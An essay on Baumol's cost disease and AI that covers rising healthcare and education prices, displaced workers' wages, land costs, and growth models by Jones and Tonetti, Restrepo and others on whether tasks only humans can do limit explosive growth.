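Part of this pattern could be measurement error, because an industry's productivity figures depend on its price index, as in construction. If hospitals improve their care by 1% a year and the index misses it, measured hospital prices rise one percentage point a year too fast and measured productivity rises one point too slowly. Such errors push the two measures in opposite directions even if true prices and productivity are unrelated. Measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the gaps are so large. Between 1950 and 2010, output per worker in manufacturing rose sixfold relative to output per worker in health, education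 and government services.

After inflation, the price of a new car halved between 1950 and 2016, while the price of repairing one rose by 75%. Factories learned to build cars with less labour, but a mechanic still works on one car at a time. Over the same period, the price of schooling rose more than fivefold and college almost sixfold. Slow productivity growth raised the price of car repair far less than that, so something else must have added to the cost of education.

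Some of the difference is that people bought more of these services. American public schools spent $2,311 per pupil in 1950 and $12,673 in 2013, in 2015 dollars. Spending on instruction per teacher, which is mostly pay, rose 2.6-fold. Most of the rest of the fivefold increase came from employing about twice as many teachers per pupil. The number of doctors per person has also more than doubled since 1960.

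The pay of skilled workers explains more of the rise in prices, but the simple model assumes that everyone's wages rise together, and they didn't. Doctors' average income tripled after inflation between 1960 and 2016, while average income in the whole economy rose by only half. Barbers and bus drivers had almost no real increase. Helland and Tabarrok argue that employers throughout the economy came to pay more for educated workers, and that hospitals and colleges had to match them. The incomes of lawyers, dentists and vets all roughly doubled, which supports this argument, but doctors' incomes still ended up about 50% higher than that comparison would predict.

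### Subsidies, rules and market power

Critics of Baumol's explanation blame government for the rising prices. They argue that public insurance and student loans let people spend more, while licences and other rules prevent new doctors and colleges from meeting the demand.

To test whether regulation raised prices, Helland and Tabarrok analysed the text of the federal rules that apply to each industry. Prices did not rise noticeably faster in industries where the rules had multiplied. But the test covers only federal rules, not the state laws that decide who may practise medicine. To test for market power, they also checked whether prices rose more in industries where the four largest firms had increased their share of sales. They found a weak relationship that disappeared when they excluded tobacco and petroleum products.

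They did not test subsidies. The economist Bryan Caplan complained about this in *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, predicting that if larger industries were given more weight, prices would be found to have risen most in the industries with the most government funding. He is probably right, but that would be weak evidence about the cause. Health and education are so large that they would dominate the comparison, and both also have slow productivity growth and highly educated staff.

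Helland and Tabarrok's best argument against their critics is that Americans kept buying more healthcare and education as prices rose. If waste or regulation alone had raised prices, people should have bought less. However, subsidies also lead people to buy more at higher prices, so the increase in purchases isn't evidence against subsidies as the cause.

Comparisons between countries help more. *You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'* (Vincent, 2026) cites a study of 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2002, which found that Baumol's mechanism helped explain the growth of health spending under very different systems. In *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, Kling favours the subsidy explanation but concedes that it is hard to reconcile with similar growth in so many countries. He adds that patients in most of these countries pay little of the cost of their care, so their policies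 may be more alike than they seem.

American health spending still looks unusual. Comparing other countries, Helland and Tabarrok found that those with 1% higher GDP per person spend about 1.4% more on health per person. In the United States, health spending has risen about 2.4% for each 1% of growth in GDP per person. The first figure compares countries at one time and the second follows one country over decades, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that American policies added to the increase. There is strong evidence that slow productivity growth raises relative prices, but much weaker evidence on how much of the rise in American medical bills and tuition it explains.

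### Services that may stop improving slowly

Vincent applied the argument to AI in a simulation of how much different goods and services cost to produce. In the simulation, faster productivity growth in software raises wages throughout the economy, and healthcare and education become even more expensive relative to everything else. This result follows from the model's assumptions that hospitals use no software and always have to match the general rise in wages, but AI may make both assumptions wrong.

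Baumol was wrong about at least one of the services he expected to improve slowly. He thought retailing could not keep raising its productivity, despite self-service and supermarkets. American retailers' output per hour has more than doubled since the late 1980s, helped by barcodes, bigger stores and online ordering. Teaching and medical advice may be the next exceptions, because much of the work is explaining things and answering questions.

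A large productivity gain doesn't necessarily make the service people buy cheaper. Helland and Tabarrok hoped in 2019 that online courses would transform teaching. Such a course may attract 25,000 students, and even if only 5% finish, it teaches 1,250 people, about 28 times as many as a university class of 45. Yet free courses have not replaced ordinary colleges. Baumol noticed in 1967 that families paid ever higher fees because good jobs required a degree. If employers keep asking for degrees, a free AI tutor could help students learn more without lowering tuition.

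Schools also look after children while they learn. An AI tutor can explain fractions to a seven-year-old, but an adult has to be in the room. Instructional staff account for about 53% of American school spending, so a school that needed a third fewer of them could save about 18% of its budget. Parents may not allow the cuts, since many judge a school by its class sizes.

Medicine also mixes thinking and physical care. Suppose a treatment costs $100, half for cognitive work and half for hands-on work. If the cognitive work becomes free and nothing else changes, the price falls to $50. The whole price then pays for hands-on work, so it rises with wages. If wages grow 2% a year faster than other prices, the treatment will cost $100 again after 35 years. Cheap cognition can therefore make a mixed service much cheaper, but only temporarily unless the hands-on work also improves.

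Buyers may also switch to something else. Coey (2025) notes that as a slowly improving service becomes more expensive, inventors have more to gain from finding a substitute. Baumol accepted that recordings and broadcasts were close substitutes for live music. People now hear far more music than they did in 1826, even though orchestras are no more productive. Still, many fans pay $100 for a concert when the recording costs $10 or less, so they evidently want something the recording lacks. People may likewise prefer a nurse's company to a chatbot's.

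Among services with no good substitute, Baumol's premise that demand will last looks most likely to hold for care. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that since the end of 2023, jobs in health and social care had grown three to four times as fast as jobs overall in the United States, Britain and Japan. The sector's share of employment was approaching 14–15%. The paper attributes most of the growth to ageing populations and backlogs of patients, which AI alone won't eliminate.

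### When office workers look for manual jobs

Baumol assumed that fast-improving industries still compete for workers. An orchestra has to raise its violinists' pay because they could earn more in those industries. If AI replaces office workers, those better-paid jobs may not exist.

Baumol noted that the costs of slowly improving services would stop rising if something isolated their labour markets and held wages down, but he thought this very unlikely. AI could have a similar effect by displacing workers into these services. Suppose home care aides earn $17 an hour, and displaced office workers increase the number of aides by 10%. If families buy 0.5% more care for each 1% fall in its price, and the price moves with wages, the wage has to fall to about $14 before all the aides find work. If families buy 2% more for each 1% fall, the wage has to fall only to about $16.20.

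Demand for care responds little to price. In Baumol's argument this made care expensive, but now it makes wages fall further as new workers enter the field. Families who buy care gain from the lower price, while both existing aides and newcomers lose. Minimum wages would stop the fall in some places, but some newcomers would then find no work.

A slowly improving service could become more expensive relative to other products, as Baumol argued, even while its dollar price falls. Suppose a haircut costs $30 and a lawyer's letter costs $300. AI cuts the letter to $3, and competition among new barbers cuts the haircut to $25. The haircut used to cost a tenth as much as the letter and now costs about eight times as much. It has also become harder to afford for an office worker who lost a $40-an-hour job and now earns $14 an hour as an aide, because paying for it takes an hour and 47 minutes of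 work instead of 45 minutes.

Care workers' wages need not fall if the people who gain from AI spend their gains on care. In the example, a 10% increase in the amount of care families want at each price would keep the aides' wage at $17. Customers who pay less for legal letters and software have more money for other things, and the owners of AI companies and chips will spend some of their profits. But a few very rich owners would probably buy much less home care than millions of families with the same total income. Whether Baumol's premise about wages holds therefore depends partly on who receives the gains from AI.

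Doctors and professors could also face lower wages. Helland and Tabarrok argue that training more programmers and engineers would eventually make healthcare cheaper, because employers across the economy compete for the same educated workers. AI that does much of these workers' jobs is like a huge increase in their number. It could reverse the rise in skilled pay that drove up the cost of hospitals and colleges, though slowly in medicine, where licensing keeps most outsiders from competing for doctors' jobs.

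### Call-centre workers and electricians

Call centres are among the first places to look for displaced workers. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* found in October 2026 that worldwide employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in only eight of the 70 quarters since 2009, all in the previous two years. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

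In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left call centres went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This supports the prediction that displaced workers lose income. It doesn't show them crowding into manual work and lowering wages there, because half stayed in similar occupations. AI may take over those occupations next, so the move could be temporary. Some people also took pay cuts when they left call centres before chatbots existed, and AI can't have caused those cuts.

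The Philippines is a large exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry's association says it added about 60,000 workers that year. The economist Emma Harrington thinks AI may now make it easier to hire workers in other countries, which Fortune (2026) suggests as one reason for the growth. An early AI translation tool had already raised international exports on eBay by 17.5%. Work that leaves an American call centre may therefore go to a lower-paid worker abroad instead of a machine, at least for a while, though the American worker has to find another job either way.

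AI also needs people to build data centres, which should raise pay in the trades. But electricians' pay had been falling behind both inflation and other workers' pay, despite frequent talk of a shortage. Their median pay rose 11%, from $56,180 in May 2019 to $62,350 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over those five years, consumer prices rose about 23% and the median pay of all American workers rose 24%.

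The data-centre boom has since changed this for some of them. In November 2025, the head of a construction recruiting company told the Wall Street Journal that workers who moved to data-centre projects often earned 25% to 30% more than before. Average pay will have risen less, because the figure covers people who moved to better-paid jobs, many of them with long hours far from home. Higher pay on these projects still affects homeowners, because builders have to offer something comparable to keep their electricians.

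Displaced office workers can't quickly bring electricians' pay back down, because an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. A home care aide can often start after a few weeks of training, so displacement may first lower pay in jobs that are easy to enter, while electricians earn more until the data-centre boom ends or enough apprentices qualify. Home care would then become cheaper and rewiring a house more expensive. Baumol's model can't represent this difference because it assumes a single wage for the whole economy. Barbers went 56 years without a real raise, which suggests that such gaps between occupations can last for decades.

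### Land, permits and subways

Baumol's model leaves out every cost except labour. A building plot in San Francisco takes no labour to produce, so changes in wages or productivity don't directly explain its price. Most of that price is scarcity rent, much of which comes from limits on building.

Baumol's argument only partly explains the cost of permits. It applies to the pay of the lawyers and planners who spend hours on an application, but not to the cost of a refusal or of a three-year wait during which a developer's money earns nothing.

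New York and Los Angeles pay 2 to 10 times as much to build a subway line as cities in other rich countries. Helland and Tabarrok blame labour contracts that require unnecessary workers and a legal system that gives many people a chance to block a project. High American wages can't explain such a gap, because American home builders hire from the same national workforce, and the inflation-adjusted cost of building houses rose by only about 40% between 1950 and the mid-2010s.

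The distinction affects what cheap cognition could do for low-paid workers. If displaced office workers push an aide's wage from $17 to $14, home care and haircuts may get cheaper too. But the aide's rent may not fall, because landlords in a city with a fixed number of homes rent to whoever can pay the most, and people who own or work for AI companies may be able to pay much more than before.

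## Whether the tasks machines cannot do hold back growth

In Baumol's town, growth slows because a growing share of workers has to teach piano, and a lesson always takes an hour. Growth would speed up again if somebody built a machine that taught piano well. Over several decades, an economy's growth therefore depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks and how quickly they improve at the tasks they already do.

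Aghion, Jones and Jones modeled this for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago, and asked why American income per person has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years, despite the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. Part of their explanation is Baumol's cost disease, in which tasks that improve slowly can hold back growth however good machines become at everything else. But growth could explode if AI took over all production and all research.

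Aghion and colleagues took the spread of automation as given and assumed that neither machines nor people got better at any particular task. Jones and Tonetti dropped both assumptions and fitted their model to American data going back to 1950.

### How automation raises growth

The model starts with a fixed list of essential tasks and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so they become the cheaper choice in one task after another.

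A firm that replaces a person with a machine as soon as the two cost the same saves nothing at first. It saves money later if the machine becomes cheaper relative to the person. Suppose a payroll clerk and a payroll program each cost $30 for the same work. If the program's cost falls by 3.6% a year relative to the clerk's, the program will cost about half as much as the clerk after 20 years.

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is then

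TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any other source of productivity. The lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of −0.1% a year, a machine share of 35% and a lead of at least 3.6 percentage points. Together these give the actual growth of 1.2% a year, nearly all of it from machines.

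Better machines would have raised productivity little if they had not also taken over more tasks. Machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had improved just as fast, the country's TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower. The size of this loss depends on σ, and it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

Part of each year's output funds research, and the resulting ideas improve machines more than people. Machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and funds still more research.

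### Two forecasts and three endings

Jones and Tonetti ran this model forward from 2020 with two sets of numbers. In their March 2026 version, if AI continues past patterns, growth per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

The other forecast assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income here means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. It can't be taken literally, because the model leaves out land, minerals and permits.

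These estimates are still changing. Jones's slides for a talk in May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, put growth in the fast case at 13% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti issued another version of the paper in November.

The fast case also starts in the past, with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice what the United States has had since. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that excludes the effect of running people and machines harder. By that measure, output per hour grew only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also found that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. If, starting in 2027, the economy behaved like the computer industry, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s. The slow forecast is harder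 to check, because it predicts almost no visible change by now.

The very long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. The table shows three outcomes that Jones and Tonetti simulate using numbers based on past patterns.

| Tasks that people still do in the end | Machines' share of income | Growth per person in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| A share that keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Stays at about 36% | Climbs very slowly towards 19% a year |
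| 3% of tasks, permanently | Falls to zero | Falls to about 0.5% a year |

The three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so an economist in 2060 could not tell from the growth figures which one the country was on.

Jones and Tonetti also discuss a case in which people must always do 5% of tasks, perhaps including calming a patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten class. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They put this rate at 0.5% a year, based on introspection.

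Even then, people would become much richer before growth slowed. On the model's formulas, if workers who now do 19% of tasks all moved into the last 5%, their productivity would rise by a factor of

(19/5)^(1/(1−σ)) ≈ 6.7

Unlimited output from machines would raise this by about another quarter, so income per person would be roughly 8.5 times today's level. In this model, tasks that always require humans slow growth only after a very large increase in living standards.

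### A small change that decides whether growth explodes

The strength of the loop from output to ideas and back is a single number, Φ. When total output rises by 1%, it pays for research that eventually raises income per person by Φ%. If the population grows at a rate n, long-run growth per person, g, must satisfy

g = Φ · (g + n)

g = Φ · n/(1 − Φ)

With the numbers for past patterns, Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1% a year, so g is 19%. With the numbers for the computer industry, Φ is about 2, so the equation has no positive solution and growth explodes.

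The long-run growth rate is very sensitive to the 0.95 figure because 0.95 is so close to 1. At 0.90, the rate would be 9% instead of 19%. Jones and Tonetti's finding of a slow transition is more reliable than their long-run growth rate, which the economy takes more than a century to approach.

Much of this depends on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used because no statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do. The tool listed tasks that each industry had needed since at least 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then used published sources to estimate how far firms had automated each task in different years. Averaging these estimates gave the automation rate, the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For private business it was 1.7%.

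Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement", and they tested what would happen if the true rate were half as high. The smallest gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement that fits the data would then fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, so the data would no longer support their main historical finding, that machines have improved much faster than people. Halving the rate in their formula for Φ, with everything else unchanged, lowers Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3% a year, less than today's. They plan to estimate the error by repeating the queries many times. That would show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent, but to check whether they are right, people would have to go through the historical records for at least some industries.

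### How quickly machines would have to take over

Critics of the model mostly argue that AI will raise the automation rate far above its historical level. The model gives a simple way to see how far it would have to rise. If machines' share of income stays steady, growth per person is roughly

0.5% + automation rate/(1 − σ)

| Human tasks that machines take over each year | Time until half of the remaining human tasks are gone | Growth per person |
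|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (American business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.9% |
| 4.2% (computer industry, 1987–2017) | 17 years | 6.5% |
| 6.7% | 10 years | 10% |
| 20.7% | 3.4 years | 30% |

The top row overstates actual growth because other influences, such as resources going to less productive firms, seem to have subtracted about 0.6 percentage points a year. Growth of 10% requires automation about four times as fast as in the past, and growth of 30% requires about twelve times. Raising the elasticity σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase automation's contribution by only 40%, so the speed of automation matters more to this dispute than the exact value of σ.

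The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. It notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Programs that can learn almost any task might quickly automate the long tail of jobs that single-purpose machines took decades to reach. The blog predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any task that growth requires among those Jones and Tonetti consider hard to automate, including rewiring a renovated building.

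The criticism of the data is fair, but the table still shows how much automation the prediction requires. Machines would have to take over half of the remaining human work in the whole economy every three and a half years, including work on building sites and hospital wards. Software alone can't do that. Doubling robot output each year would supply one robot per builder and care aide by 2034, and robot makers would need to expand even faster than that.

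One of Coey's more specific objections is that, in the model, a new idea improves machines at every task in the same way. Companies should instead aim their research at the tasks that limit output, because those offer the largest profits. This would speed up growth, but the incentive has existed for decades. Americans have spent huge sums on construction and healthcare in that time, and a house still takes about as many hours to build as in 1962. Cheap research would help most where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, and less where it is a rule or the small size of building firms.

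Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. A company can copy an AI agent as many times as it has chips to run the copies, whereas a country can't quickly double its population. If scarce human labour limits growth, digital workers remove that limit for any task an agent can do. But adding a billion digital accountants doesn't add any plumbers, so digital workers raise growth permanently only if they can also control robots or find ways to make physical work such as plumbing unnecessary.

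Another objection to the forecast is that AI might change how fast research produces ideas. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas grow only a third as fast as research spending, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Coey argues that AI might help scientists search and combine earlier work. If that raised the fraction from a third to a half, Φ would increase from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would explode with no other change. This is the most damaging objection, because the old relationship between spending and ideas comes entirely from human research. But nobody yet has good data on how much AI has changed that relationship across science.

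People often remove a bottleneck by redesigning the work around it, and a fixed list of tasks can account for this. For example, antibiotics removed most of the need for ulcer surgery without automating any surgery. Jones and Tonetti would treat the pill as a new procedure for the old task of curing ulcers. The historical data therefore already include a good deal of redesign. AI changes the forecast only if it finds such substitutes faster than people did, which is plausible in medicine but harder to imagine for roofing a house.

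Coey concedes that suggesting additions to a model is much easier than building one.

### The case for explosive growth

Adding machines to an economy with a fixed number of workers normally brings smaller and smaller gains, because eventually there aren't enough workers to operate them. If machines can do all the work, each new machine adds as much as the last. Suppose $100 worth of robots and chips produces $60 of goods a year, and the owners reinvest half of that. If $10 worth of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows by $20 in the first year, and both the stock and output grow by 20% a year. This growth could continue as long as there were enough materials, energy and space for more machines.

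In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) also considered how new ideas affect growth. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce twice as much using existing methods. If some of the new workers are researchers, they also improve the methods, so output more than doubles. Human populations no longer grow faster when countries get richer, but a population of AI workers would, because companies could spend their extra income on more chips. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that growth about ten times as fast as today's was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence was unwarranted.

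Davidson, Halperin and colleagues studied a network of research fields in which progress in one field speeds up the others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips that run better software. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can explode in this model even with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore more about whether machines clear bottlenecks faster than the bottlenecks slow growth than about whether bottlenecks exist.

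Data could strengthen the feedback further. A robot that packs boxes also records how it packed them, and those records help train robots for similar work. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) show that this can produce an explosion at a finite date even when tasks are hard to substitute and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. Data improve the work machines already do and help them take on new work, and data don't wear out as equipment does. But they also find that data help closely related tasks much more than distant ones, so ten million hours of packing boxes may teach a robot very little about bathing a patient.

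Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly, but consider growth of 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Double-digit growth would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and speed up research. People would also have to keep spending heavily on the automated products, firms would need customers for the extra output, and cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.

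The condition about spending connects this debate to Baumol's. If people spend what AI saves them on nursing care and houses near the centre of town, the slow growth of those products has a larger effect on total growth.

Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in that time, and 16.6% multiplies it by ten. A tenfold increase by 2041 is hard to picture when housing and healthcare take so much of spending, unless robots arrive early or entirely new products come to make up most of it. Moll and Imas have bet that US income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. A single year of 15% growth would refute them, but they could still win if growth stayed in double digits below that.

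### Restrepo's division between essential and optional work

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumed that computers will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power. He divided work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or making discoveries, must increase for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work could stay at its present level without stopping growth elsewhere.

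Computing power is scarce at first, so society uses it where it adds the most. As the supply grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere. Output then grows in line with computing power, whether or not people keep working.

In Restrepo's model, wages move towards the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If AI could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work with $2 of computing power, no employer would pay a bookkeeper much more than $2 for that hour. An hour of a nurse's work might take $50 of computing power, so nurses would earn more, at least until computing became cheaper. Labour's share of total income eventually falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not.

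Restrepo reaches the opposite conclusion about workers from Jones and Tonetti, mainly because their assumptions differ. If people must permanently do 3% of essential tasks, nearly all income ends up going to the workers who do them, whereas it goes to the owners of computers if computers can do every essential task.

Whether a job is a bottleneck also depends on what people want. Stand-up comedy is supplementary to factory production, which can double without any more of it. But if food, power and medicine become cheap and people spend most of their money on live performances, those performances will make up most of the economy by value, and measured growth will slow. Nobody knows yet how strongly people will prefer human work once machines do it equally well.

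### What happened when computing became plentiful

Computing is the best historical test of whether other inputs become scarce when one becomes abundant, because no other input has become cheaper for so long. US businesses bought vastly more computing, but the share of their income that went to computers fell from a peak of 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, so other inputs must have been the scarce ones.

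Capital's share of business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, so labour's share fell by nine points. Computers' share also fell, so the gains went to the owners of other kinds of capital. This suggests that people were not the scarce input, even though somebody has to decide what to compute. Jones's February slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* do call talented people the scarce input, and the figures don't rule out large gains for a minority of talented workers. Nor do they show that buildings or machines had become scarce, because the accounts count profits from market power and patents as capital income.

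Computing has become scarce again since then. Carollo and colleagues note that the AI boom has raised the prices of memory chips and other data-centre equipment. Businesses are also spending far more on computing. The 3.0% figure largely predates this boom. An input that was plentiful for twenty years can become a bottleneck when someone finds a valuable new use for it, so its owners' share of income can rise again after falling.

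### Software flaws that wait for a repair

In software security, the bottleneck can move from finding problems to fixing them. AI can search a program for flaws far faster than people can, but somebody still has to check each report and repair the program.

Suppose the volunteers who maintain a popular program can check and repair five flaws a week. When human researchers reported four a week, the volunteers kept up, and better searching made the program safer. If AI reports 50 a week, the backlog grows by 45, and an AI that found 100 would still leave repairs at five a week.

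Not every flaw is dangerous, but the delay raises the risk of an attack, because an attacker with a similar AI can find the same flaws and needs only one that still works. In the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones warns that weak links may slow AI's benefits but speed up its risks, because breaking one essential link can do great damage.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that checking is the last weak link. Even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, human oversight, limits the economy. If σ is 0.3 and the amount of checking stays the same, unlimited output of the other 99% would raise total output only about sevenfold.

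But repairing software is also cognitive work. AI can write the repair and run thousands of tests on it, leaving the volunteers to approve the result. If they come to trust the tests, the backlog could shrink quickly. The bottleneck moves from one kind of thinking to another, and it doesn't persist because of a shortage of materials or land. Human checking would remain a permanent limit only where people can't verify AI's work with less effort, or where the law requires a person to answer for it.

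### Who gains when scarcity moves

We can also use the model's formula for the whole economy to work out who gets paid. Suppose an economy earns $100, of which $33 pays for cognitive tasks and $67 for everything else. If machines do the cognitive tasks without limit and nothing else changes, output rises to $118 at σ = 0.3. The cognitive tasks no longer need to be paid for, so the whole $118 goes to the people who supply everything else. Their income rises by about three-quarters while the economy grows by 18%, because they receive both the $18 of growth and the $33 that used to go to cognitive workers.

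Those gains go to whoever owns something still scarce, such as an electrician's skills, a site in San Francisco or a memory-chip factory. Displaced cognitive workers share in the gains only if they own such things, can move into the remaining work or receive part of the money through taxes.

How long an owner keeps the gain depends on how quickly others can add to the supply. High pay for electricians attracts apprentices, who qualify in four or five years. High memory prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, and prices collapsed at the end of previous booms. In a city that restricts building, high rents add no land and may lead to few new homes. Landowners are therefore likely to keep their gains the longest, unless the city changes its rules or people move elsewhere.

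Owners of AI models are in a weaker position than their importance suggests. If several companies offer equally good models, competition pushes the price of cognition down towards the cost of running the chips, and customers get most of the benefit. An AI company earns more while its model is clearly better than its rivals' or while chips are too scarce for rivals to expand. In Restrepo's economic model, the owners of computing power eventually collect almost all income, but only because their machines have also taken over the physical work that limits output today.

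Workers can benefit when machines take over part of their job, because the tasks left to them become the scarce ones. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. The United States now has more radiologists than it did then, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do more than read scans. If AI took over 75% of their tasks, each radiologist could handle four times as many patients, and each hour of the remaining work would be worth more.

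Higher pay for radiologists also requires more demand for scans. If AI let each radiologist read four times as many scans but hospitals ordered only twice as many, they would need half as many radiologists, and pay could fall. American demand for scans has grown as the population has aged, and AI has not yet taken over most of the job, so radiologists' success so far is weak evidence about what would happen if it did. Jones expects ride-hailing drivers' wages to fall, because a self-driving car can do the whole job and leaves drivers no scarce task to sell.
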